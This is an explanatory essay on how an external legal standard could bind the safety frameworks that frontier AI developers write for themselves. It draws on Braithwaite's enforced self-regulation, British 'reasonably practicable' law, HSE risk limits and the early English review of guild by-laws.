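# How an External Standard Can Bind the Safety Rules AI Developers Write for Themselves

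## What it means for an external standard to bind a company's own rules

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains highly capable AI models, sets out how it will test them for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds any. Frontier developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them, but the companies still write the text. Regulators of mines, food plants and chemical works also let firms draft their own safety rules and then hold the firms to them. It is harder to settle what a regulator may demand of the rules themselves. An external standard is a general requirement, set by a legislature or some other outside body, against which the regulator can judge a company's rules. It binds those rules if the company has to change any rule that falls short of the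 standard, even one it obeys exactly.

Suppose that a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model is "substantially accelerating" AI research compared with historical rates. The company tests a new model and finds that its researchers work about twice as fast with it. The committee in charge decides that a doubling is not substantial, records its reasons and releases the model with the old safeguards. An auditor who compares the company's conduct with its framework will find no fault, because the company ran the tests on schedule, the right people made the decision, and the framework let them decide what "substantially" meant. The company has followed its framework even if such a model is dangerous without stronger safeguards.

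The events are hypothetical, but the wording is real. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that Google DeepMind had dropped a number from one threshold. The earlier version mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 pace, while the later one has only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The old figure was only an example, but it gave outsiders a number to argue from.

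Two tests apply to such a case. Content review tests whether an internal rule, meaning a rule the company wrote for its own conduct, meets the external standard. A compliance check tests whether conduct follows the internal rule. The developer in the example passes the compliance check, but whether its rule passes content review depends on the standard. The word "substantially" would make the rule fail under a law that required thresholds an outsider can measure. If the law required only a threshold of some kind, the rule would pass and the developer would still release the model.

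A law can provide for checking whether a company's plan meets a standard, whether the company follows the plan, or both. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it. But the firm does not have to carry the plan out, as Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation*. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts more emphasis on compliance. METR, the research organisation that proposed safety frameworks in 2023, quotes the law in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" a framework, and the framework must describe the developer's approach to a list of subjects. At plants that handle dangerous chemicals, inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency check both whether the plant's risk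 plan meets the agency's regulation and whether the plant has followed the plan.

Review of a rule's content can also come after the rule takes effect. American meat and poultry plants write their own plans for controlling contamination and use them without prior approval. The Department of Agriculture can later find that a plan does not meet its requirements.

### What a safety framework contains

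Zhu counted twelve developers that had published a framework by September 2026. METR names twelve in its survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. At the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. The number of published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). It seems not to have changed since. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

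Most frameworks cover a short list of risk categories: cyberattacks, AI systems that act with little human involvement, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each category, the developer usually sets capability thresholds and commits to applying specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached them. This is usually called an if-then commitment, a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses.

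In the second version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help is measured against what someone could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. The thresholds are fairly concrete, but OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

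A framework should also specify who may approve a release and who may stop one. Nvidia gives each model one of five risk scores. A business-unit leader must approve a detailed risk assessment at the fourth score, and an independent committee must do so at the fifth. Few frameworks are this clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that readers often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto, and that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as a pause in development. In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Several developers have since revised their frameworks.

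Stelling and colleagues also scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The scores mostly reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and one of the scorers led the earlier work that produced the benchmark. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will accept. Many use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and several measure their risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could take on more risk together without any company breaking its own rules. This matters for content review because a reviewer who cannot find a tolerated level of risk in a framework cannot test its thresholds against the company's own aims, and so has to use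 an outside standard.

Developers also revise their frameworks. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments and classed 230 of them (75 per cent) as weakening the commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. That percentage excludes the 173 new commitments developers added. The exact share is somewhat uncertain, because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded the texts independently. Whatever the share, a compliance checker who starts from the current text accepts every earlier loosening as part of the baseline.

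According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers follow their safety frameworks are limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

### Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed a system that contains both tests. Braithwaite, a criminologist at the Australian Institute of Criminology, thought that detailed government rules brought delay, cost and outdated technology, and that trusting companies to regulate themselves was naive. He meant his model to avoid both problems.

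Under this approach, the government would compel each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. The company would submit them to a regulatory agency, which would either approve them or, if it found them too lax, send them back for revision. Citizens' groups and other interested parties could comment on the draft at this stage. Once the rules were in force, the company would do most of the enforcing itself, at its own expense, through an internal compliance group that was independent of management. Government inspectors would mainly oversee this group, auditing its independence, efficiency and toughness and looking closely at how many violators the company had disciplined. Firms too small to afford such a group would remain under ordinary government inspection.

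Two further provisions strengthen the model's enforcement. If management overruled the compliance group, the group's director would have to report it to the agency or face criminal liability. The agency could then concentrate its prosecutions on companies that repeatedly overruled their compliance groups. Breaking the approved rules would itself be punishable by law, even though a private company had written them.

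Braithwaite expected that last step to sound radical. He defended it by saying that agencies would ratify private rules only if these were "consonant with legislatively enacted minimum standards". This condition is the external standard in his scheme. The legislature sets the minimum, in one of several forms that he sketched for mining, accounting and pollution. The agency decides whether a company's rules meet it, and the company chooses how to meet it. Without a legislated minimum, an agency that wanted to send rules back could rely on little except its own opinion of what was strict enough.

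Braithwaite used company accounts as his example. Most countries required accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards. Prosecutors found such phrases almost useless because a defendant could always find an eminent accountant to call its methods acceptable. Tighter wording that suited a bank would not suit a manufacturer or a backyard business. Braithwaite proposed that each company write specific accounting rules for itself and that the agency ratify them. Any departure from the ratified rules would then count by definition as an unacceptable practice, so the prosecutor would no longer have to argue about what was fair.

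This makes compliance much easier to check, but an official must still interpret the vague phrase at the approval stage, when deciding whether the proposed rules would produce fair accounts. The official is in a better position than the prosecutor, because sending a draft back does not require proof of guilt. But a company can have an eminent accountant argue its case at this stage too. The model's advantage therefore depends on how well the minimum standard equips the official to refuse.

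### Management-based regulation and its neighbours

Coglianese and Lazer treated arrangements of this sort as a form of management-based regulation. They classified regulation by whether it intervenes at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. Requiring every factory to fit a certain filter intervenes at the acting stage, while limiting chimney emissions intervenes at the output stage. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. It requires firms to study their hazards and make plans and internal rules toward a public goal, but lets them choose the means. The regulator typically specifies what a plan must include, such as hazard identification, procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, and staff training.

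Braithwaite's model is a demanding version of this. Prior approval, a duty to carry out the plan and outside audits are optional in the wider class, so it also includes the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals.

Under voluntary self-regulation, nobody requires a firm to plan at all. The first safety frameworks were of this kind, and developers could amend or withdraw them freely. Disclosure duties are closer to management-based regulation. When a government wants firms to publish information so that the public can make better choices, Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as the goal of the regulation, not as a method. When it hopes that collecting the information will make managers behave differently, they count the duty as an elementary form of management-based regulation, since it doesn't require plans and procedures based on what the firm has learned. A duty only to publish whatever safety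 policy a developer has would be a similarly weak form. Detailed rules are more prescriptive than management-based regulation, because officials choose the test, the limit or the equipment, and a firm complies by doing as it is told.

Coglianese and Lazer expected the case for management-based regulation to be strongest when two conditions hold. The first is that regulators find the social output hard to measure, which makes a performance limit impractical. The second is that the regulated firms differ from one another or change their technology quickly, so a single prescribed method would suit few of them for long. Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition. The harms that frameworks address are rare or have not yet happened, so a regulator cannot set a limit on them and wait to count breaches. It meets the second mainly because the technology changes fast. Variety between firms is a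 weaker reason here than it was for the thousands of plants Coglianese and Lazer had in mind, because there are only about a dozen developers and an agency could in principle study each one.

### Why leave the detail to companies

The first argument is that companies know more. In the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that head office sent inspectors without warning twice a year, usually three of them for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors could also do things that officials had no legal power to do. One quality manager slipped under-strength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them or write down 100 per cent. These are anecdotes from interviews, mostly with large and reputable firms, and they show what a motivated company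 can do.

Braithwaite's scheme could also respond to new hazards faster. When research uncovers one, a rule for a whole industry may take years, because every type of firm it affects will object to some part of it. Under the scheme, the agency would tell all companies at once to write stricter rules. It might then negotiate for a long time with the reluctant ones, but the willing ones would already be working under their new rules instead of waiting for the final text of an industry-wide rule before spending money. An agency could also let one company replace an old test with a better one without setting a precedent for others that had nothing to put in its place.

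Differences between firms provide a subtler argument for approving rules firm by firm, which Braithwaite took from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A firm that cares only about money will obey a standard if obeying costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught. Tightening the standard makes obeying much more expensive but leaves the expected penalty about the same. The firms that still comply perform better, but others stop complying and risk the penalty, and past some point total performance gets worse. That point comes sooner for a firm with an old plant than for one about to build. An agency that approves rules firm by firm can require more of the firms that can do more at low cost. However, the argument depends on the expected penalty staying the same, and a legislature can raise it.

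None of this answers the basic objection, which Braithwaite raised himself, that companies may be more capable than the government of regulating their business but are "not necessarily more willing". He expected a voluntary programme to stop violations that cost the company money, violations that made no financial difference to it, and some whose prevention would later make staff more loyal. He thought managers would commonly ignore recommendations that went beyond this. Coglianese and Lazer added that firms lack a motive to reveal what they know. This weakens content review in particular, because the official who reviews a rule may depend on the company for the facts that would show the rule is too lax.

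Evidence from AI companies partly supports the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments which found that companies had done most about marking AI-generated content and least about securing model weights, the trained parameters needed to copy a model. Braithwaite would have predicted uneven results, but not this order, because weights are a company's own property and self-interest alone should have led companies to do a good deal to protect them. They may have done more than they disclosed.

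A company's unwillingness can affect how it writes its rules as well as how it applies them. Checking compliance without reviewing content gives a developer a financial reason to promise less if it is fined for each breach of its own framework but not for having a lax one. The record of revisions does not show this happening so far. Of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 78 per cent were weakenings in revisions completed before California's duty took effect in January 2026, compared with 72 per cent in those completed afterwards. But there were only six revisions on each side, and developers were already loosening their commitments before any fine was possible, so the comparison can neither confirm nor rule out that fines encourage weaker rules.

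## Choosing a standard that can show a rule to be inadequate

If companies have a motive to write lax rules, a reviewer needs a standard that gives grounds for rejecting such rules. Suppose a coal company writes a rule requiring its staff to inspect the roof of each underground roadway once a month, but a roof can become dangerous in much less than a month. The table shows when the rule would fail under each kind of standard.

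| External standard | When the monthly-inspection rule fails |
|---|---|
| List of required topics | Only if the list includes something that the rule leaves out |
| Industry practice | If most other mines inspect more often |
| State of the art | If the best-run mines use a safer method |
| Reasonable care | If a careful mine owner would inspect more often |
| Reasonable practicability | Unless more frequent inspection would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth |
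| Numerical risk limit | If a miner's yearly chance of death is above the limit |
| Improvement on past performance | If the rule would not reduce deaths by the required amount |

A reviewer can check rules against a list of topics without understanding the subject, so the list is easy to apply and easy to satisfy. California's requirement that a framework describe the developer's approach to certain subjects is largely of this kind. A list can do more if its items restrict what the rules may say. Braithwaite suggested that Congress list criteria that every company's accounting rules would have to satisfy. A criterion requiring the rules to explain how the company values its stock would exclude almost nothing, but one forbidding the company to value stock above its likely sale price would exclude some bad rules.

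Comparison with industry practice can show that one company has fallen behind its competitors, but not that the whole industry is lax. Braithwaite sketched instructions that a legislature might give by statute to the agency approving coal companies' rules. He suggested instructing the agency not to accept the existing state of the art in safety, because American miners were three times as likely as British miners to die at work. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), similarly tells its inspectors that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not reduce risk enough. The problem is worse with only a dozen frontier developers, because each company's rules are a noticeable part of the practice a reviewer would judge them against. If several developers loosen their thresholds in the same year, they also loosen the standard.

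A legislature could instead require the best methods available anywhere. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE's account of how it makes decisions, objects that such standards often ignore cost. A standard of this kind would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

Braithwaite's other two examples for coal mines based the standard on past performance. The statute could declare that the minimum safety level under the 1977 mine safety act was too low, and forbid the agency to approve any company's rules that did not guarantee better results. Or it could direct the agency to run its approvals so as to halve the rates of death and injury in coal mines by a certain year. Either standard could show a rule to be inadequate even if every mine already follows it. However, a target for the whole industry does not specify how much each company's rules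 must contribute, and the agency may not learn that it has approved weak rules until the deadline arrives. The target also needs a starting figure, which coal mines had because miners died every year. The catastrophes that safety frameworks address are too rare, or too hypothetical, for a regulator to require half as many.

### Reasonable practicability

Reasonable care, the standard in negligence claims, requires the precautions a careful person would take in the circumstances. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, the House of Lords held that the circumstances include how badly a particular worker could be hurt. It rejected Lord Justice Asquith's view, in the court below, that only the chance of injury counted. But the claimant ordinarily has to prove that the defendant was careless, and may know much less about the defendant's business than the defendant does.

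British workplace law uses a stricter test. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed Mr Edwards as he walked along it. His widow sued, and the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts that the Board said shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

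Asquith, who also sat in this case, explained how to decide that. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of the precaution, and has a defence only if this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, which must be tiny by comparison. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The widow won, and under this test a precaution whose burden somewhat exceeds its benefit is still compulsory.

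Parliament applied the test to employers generally in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and failing to do so is a crime. Under section 40, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. Harold Walker, the minister who answered, refused. He argued, in Hansard's *Health and Safety Breaches (Proof)*, that defendants would already have considered what precautions were practicable, because their duty required it.

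The burden of proof would help a reviewer of company rules at least as much as it helps a prosecutor. If a reviewer suspects that monthly inspections are too rare, the company would have to show that weekly inspections would be grossly disproportionate, and the reviewer would not have to work out the right interval. A company that never considered weekly inspections would have trouble showing this. Section 40 applies only to criminal proceedings under British safety law, so an AI statute would need its own version.

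HSE also tells its inspectors that a company cannot argue that it is too poor to afford a precaution, and that if several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even when a slightly less protective one would be much cheaper. HSE lets a company relax its controls when circumstances change, but only if the relaxed controls still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A comparable duty on AI developers would have required them to justify each loosened commitment that Zhu recorded. HSE can also reject a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a specific operation is acceptably safe) if the proposed design leaves too much risk.

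HSE accepts one exception that could matter a great deal for AI. In some legal contexts, if the essence of a business depends on a dangerous design, HSE could not block the business by rejecting the design. It could only require the company to reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a frontier developer could plausibly claim this exception, since its business is to build the most capable models. The test might then require better safeguards around a model without ever stopping the company from building it.

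The European Commission thought the British test too lenient. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure safety "in every aspect related to the work" and did not mention practicability. The Commission sued the United Kingdom in 2005, arguing that British employers could escape responsibility by proving that a precaution cost too much. The government replied that its courts applied the test objectively, regardless of an employer's finances, and that Britain had long recorded some of the lowest accident numbers in the EU.

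In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the action. The judges held that the directive did not require employers to be liable for accidents regardless of fault. The Commission had conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk, and it had not made clear what their duty included beyond liability when an accident happened. The Court found only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, so the ruling does not quite endorse the British test. McDonald warned in *Being reasonable* that the dispute might continue, because the Advocate General advising the Court had supported dismissal but expressed reservations about clauses of this kind.

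Trade unions also had doubts. ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute, described a case in which the layout of a work site created a serious danger of electrocution. The court accepted that the employer had done everything reasonably practicable solely because the workers had not followed their instructions. Someone reviewing a company's rules could make a similar mistake by approving a sensible instruction to staff without asking whether a safer design would make it unnecessary.

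### Calculating what a company must spend

Consider a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and a precaution would cut it to 1 in 1,000,000 for the plant's remaining 25 years. The expected number of deaths averted is:

20 × (0.00001 − 0.000001) × 25 = 0.0045

If preventing a death is assumed to be worth £2 million, the precaution has a benefit of £9,000. The company may refuse it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to that sum. HSE expresses this limit as a disproportion factor, the multiple of the benefit that the cost must exceed before the company can refuse. With a factor of 10, the company must take the precaution if it costs up to about £90,000.

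The assumed value is close to the official one. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2024/25, in 2025 prices, which would raise the answer to about £102,000. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* has a similar example at 2003 values, which includes injuries, assumes that the company eliminates the risk entirely, and gives roughly £93,000.

The disproportion factor is more open to argument. HSE has not produced a formula for it. Separate HSE guidance on cost-benefit analysis mentions rules of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. If all 20 people were workers, a factor of 3 would reduce the sum from £90,000 to £27,000. A company may also discount future benefits. At 1.5 per cent a year, the highest rate that HSE allowed for safety benefits in its 2003 figures, £90,000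 falls to about £75,000.

HSE does not let a company rely on this arithmetic alone. The company cannot use it to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. HSE also expects the company to show how the result changes with the inputs, some of which may be uncertain by a factor of three or more.

### Numerical limits on risk

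HSE has suggested limits above which it regards a risk as intolerable, meaning unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. Below 1 in a million per year, HSE considers the risk broadly acceptable and usually asks for nothing more unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. Between these levels, the company has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

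HSE added a limit for large accidents because the public reacts more strongly to many deaths at once. An accident that could kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

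A numerical limit leaves no room to argue about cost. If a company's rules expose its workers to a 1 in 500 chance of death each year, the rules fail. But few rules are that bad, and HSE itself says the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British mining and quarrying was 1 in 14,564, so a mine could have been more than fourteen times as dangerous as the average without reaching the limit.

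The limits would not help in the chemical plant example either. A neighbour who would die in the explosion faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of it each year, well inside the limit for the public, so a reviewer relying only on the limit could not require the precaution. A reviewer applying reasonable practicability could require it, which would reduce the neighbour's annual risk to 1 in a million.

Reasonable practicability has the opposite weakness, because a very dangerous activity can pass if every available precaution is too expensive. HSE therefore uses both standards together, so that a ceiling on risk applies even when further safety would cost too much. If an AI developer claimed the exception for the essence of its business, a ceiling might be the only part of the scheme that could stop a project.

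HSE describes its figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, but industry has not always treated them that way. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues called their paper on the subject *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

### Disputed probabilities in AI

These calculations all need a probability. The owner of a chemical plant can estimate one from the failure records of valves and pipes. Frontier AI has few past accidents from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is.

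Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk of someone using a model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. One analyst puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000 over the next year, and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. At £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £20 million on the safeguard for that year under the first estimate, but only up to £2,000 under the second. HSE's usual checks for uncertainty are not designed for estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

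British practice offers two partial answers. HSE accepts that under uncertainty a decision may have to rest more on the severity of the harm than on its likelihood. The developer also bears the burden of proof, and it will struggle to prove that a safeguard is grossly disproportionate if it cannot defend its probability estimate. Applied strictly, though, this would make almost any safeguard compulsory, including some that achieve very little. A developer could also reply that HSE expects companies to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, and that the attack is speculative.

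Developers have mostly avoided the problem by using capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that these thresholds use a model's capabilities as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. Many organisations also measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. But they choose different baselines, one of which is human performance, so two developers could report different amounts of added risk for equally dangerous models.

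*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that modeling every risk scenario completely is extremely difficult, and recommends starting with a limited number of defined scenarios. It also recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them. A reviewer could apply this standard today without estimating any probabilities, and it would probably rule out wording like "substantially accelerating". However, a threshold could meet this standard and still be much too high.

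*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to connect capability thresholds to the harm itself. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Such a threshold is more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

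This would let a reviewer test the company's reasoning, because the company would have to explain how it got from the level of risk it tolerates to the level of capability at which it acts. But a company that sets its own risk threshold can choose a lenient one. According to the paper, regulators are the most legitimate bodies to define these thresholds, and I don't see how the thresholds can work as an external standard unless someone outside the company sets them.

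Reasonable practicability may also be easier to apply to AI than it looks from the arithmetic, because the cost of a safeguard is much less uncertain than its benefit. If one developer already uses a safeguard at modest cost, a competitor with a similar model will find it hard to argue that the cost would be grossly disproportionate, whatever the probability of an attack. This comparison only works for safeguards that someone has already adopted, so it can make developers with weaker safeguards catch up, but it can't show whether those with the strongest safeguards are doing enough.

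### When to use principles and when to use rules

Reasonable practicability is a fairly general principle, and a legislature could choose something more specific. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) considers how specific the law on frontier AI should be. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules are easier and less expensive to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would best serve its aim.

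Schuett and colleagues recommended that policymakers start mainly with principles and have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. They said governments should urgently build regulatory capacity and the law should probably become more rule-based over time. Their recommendations explicitly assume that the risks are poorly understood and change rapidly, that many safety practices are at an early stage, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but can still assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions might have reason to prefer more rules.

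Content review depends most on the assumption that regulators are better at assessing rules than at drafting them. This seems plausible because finding a flaw in a document usually takes less knowledge than writing a good one. But regulators' limited expertise makes assessment harder too. A regulator that doesn't know how dangerous a capability is can't tell whether a company has set its threshold too high. A principle like "safe and secure" helps that regulator very little. A standard of reasonable practicability is no more specific about AI, but it helps more because the company has to justify leaving out a precaution.

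Later evidence suggests that some requirements are ready to become rules. Most frameworks already have capability thresholds, so a rule requiring them would require little change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes inconsistent baselines for measuring marginal risk. A regulator could also require every developer to use the same baseline, even without knowing which safeguards work best. It is much harder to write a rule for judging whether safeguards are adequate, and a principle still seems preferable there.

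### Whether a vague standard gives fair warning

One objection to a principle is that a company may not know what it requires until a regulator rejects the company's rules or a court convicts it. Agence Europe's *Commission's arguments against United Kingdom on health and safety at work* reported a related complaint about British law. The Commission argued that what is "reasonable" is by nature subjective, and that Britain was avoiding its responsibility by leaving the question to the courts. The Commission was worried about workers, but employers have grounds for complaint too, because the duty is a criminal one and they have to prove their own defence.

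Court decisions have clarified the standard less than one might expect, although the usual reply is that decided cases and official guidance fill in its meaning over time. HSE tells its inspectors that the courts have given little guidance beyond *Edwards*, and no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate.

Guidance has done much more to spell out what the standard requires. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with major chemical hazards, describes a set of general documents that parts of HSE use to develop advice for their own sectors. HSE thinks most of its judgements probably involve comparing what a company does with relevant good practice, so inspectors rarely have to weigh cost against risk from scratch. A factory owner can read the guidance on machine guards and know fairly well what an inspector will expect.

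An AI developer could not yet do the same. HSE requires an explicit evaluation of risk where good practice does not clearly establish which controls are necessary, as is the case in much of frontier AI, so the reply to the objection is weak in the early years.

The objection is much weaker if a regulator reviews the rules before they take effect. The regulator returns an inadequate draft with a request for changes and doesn't punish the company. In Braithwaite's scheme, penalties apply to breaches of the approved rules, which the company wrote itself and can hardly claim not to understand. The vague standard then causes delay and redrafting. If the regulator publishes its reasons for each rejection, the next company also has some warning. A law that fined developers for an inadequate framework without earlier review would need much clearer guidance before the first fine.

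## Giving the standard legal force over the rule

Even a well-chosen standard changes nothing in a company's rules unless someone has authority to act on it. In law, a standard is superior to a rule when a court or an official can act against the rule because it conflicts with the standard. A court may declare the rule void for everyone, or may only refuse to apply it in the dispute it is hearing. A regulator may be able to order the company to write a new one. If a court voids the mine's rule that staff inspect the roof once a month, the mine is left with no inspection rule, and the miners are safer only if someone can also make the company write a better one.

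English judges began striking down the rules of private organisations more than four centuries ago, using a standard only a few words long.

### By-laws and the law of the land

A medieval guild regulated a trade in its town. If it held letters patent, a formal grant from the Crown, it could make by-laws, search for illegal goods and fine offenders. By the sixteenth century, nearly a hundred companies and associations regulated virtually all of London's crafts and trades, according to *The Corporate Origins of Judicial Review* (Bilder, 2006). Their members presumably knew these trades better than any official did, but they also had an interest in keeping competitors out.

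In 1437, after petitioners complained that guilds were making unlawful and unreasonable ordinances, Parliament required guilds to submit their by-laws to the justices of the peace or the governors of their city. A guild that used a by-law these officials found "not lawful or not reasonable" risked losing its powers and being fined £10. In London in 1487, officials cancelled ordinances they disapproved of, and the leaves were removed from the guild's book. An act of 1504 gave the review to the Crown's senior judges and ministers. Over the following century, the standard settled into the formula that by-laws must not be "repugnant" (contrary) to the laws of the realm.

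The Ipswich Tailors' Case of 1614 tested a by-law that had already passed this review. The by-law barred anyone from working as a tailor in Ipswich until he had presented himself to the guild's master and wardens, proved that he had served a seven-year apprenticeship, and satisfied them that he was a competent workman. William Shening worked in the town for twenty days without doing any of this, and the guild sued him for £3 13s 4d. Shening replied that he had served his seven years elsewhere and had made clothes only for the family of Anthony Penny, who had hired him as a household servant.

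Sir Edward Coke, then Chief Justice of the King's Bench, wrote the report of the case that appears in *The Selected Writings and Speeches of Sir Edward Coke* (2003). The judges held that the common law let anyone work in a lawful trade. Parliament had since required an apprenticeship, which Shening had served, and the guild could not add a condition of its own. The judges thought a power to approve newcomers invited extortion and let the old and rich members of a trade oppress the young ones. They accepted that a guild could make by-laws for the good order of its trade, but not ones that stopped anyone from practising it.

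The court held that the earlier approval saved the guild only from the £40 penalty in the 1504 act and left the judges free to decide whether the by-law was lawful. The guild recovered nothing from its suit against Shening, who needed no one's permission to challenge the by-law because he could do so in his defence.

A different report of the dispute, which a modern case digest summarises as *Ipswich Clothworkers’ Case; Ipswich Taylors v Sherring*, adds that a corporation could not decide whether someone had infringed its patent, because it would then be judge in its own cause. A framework that lets a developer decide whether its safeguards are sufficient has a similar flaw. The comparison is limited, though, because the judges raised the point to protect people whom a corporation wanted to punish, and a developer that judges itself leniently isn't punishing anyone.

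Bilder found at least six reported by-law cases from the 1590s alone, and the guilds and towns won some of them. The courts upheld a London by-law against selling unwholesome drugs, and another that required all cloth to be taken to a central hall, for a fee, before it was sold. They rejected a St Albans by-law that let the town imprison people who refused to pay a local tax, because such imprisonment violated Magna Carta.

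*Davenant v Hurdis* (1599) concerned a by-law of the Merchant Tailors' company in London that required members to give half of their cloth-finishing work to fellow members. The lawyer defending it argued that if kingdoms need general laws, particular societies should be allowed particular ones. Braithwaite makes much the same argument for fitting rules to each company. Coke, then a barrister on the other side, replied that a by-law ought to serve the public good and not private gain. The court agreed with him that this by-law created a monopoly.

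A corporation could not avoid the limit by obtaining a generous charter. In 1616 Chief Justice Hobart said that the law would supply the condition even if the charter did not mention it.

### Bilder's account of judicial review

Judicial review, in the American sense, is the power of courts to strike down legislation that conflicts with the Constitution. Bilder argues that it grew out of the practice of reviewing by-laws. Some of the first English settlements in North America, including Virginia and Massachusetts Bay, were corporations, and many of the people behind them belonged to London companies. The settlements' founding documents carried over the limit that by-laws could not be repugnant to the laws of England. Colonial courts and the Privy Council in London applied this limit to colonial assemblies' laws, and after independence "the Constitution" replaced "the laws of England" as the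 standard. When the Supreme Court wrote in *Marbury v Madison* (1803) that an act repugnant to the Constitution is void, it used "repugnant" as earlier courts had used it for invalid by-laws.

Some other historians trace judicial review to a belief in a higher law that binds even Parliament, relying on Coke's remarks in *Dr Bonham's Case*. Bilder reads that case as another dispute about a corporation, since it concerned a medical college that had imprisoned an unlicensed doctor. Philip Hamburger accepts that the review of corporate acts was the closest precedent but thinks wider ideas about law and the duty of judges mattered more. Bilder's claim is about what people were used to doing, so it is hard to settle from statements of theory.

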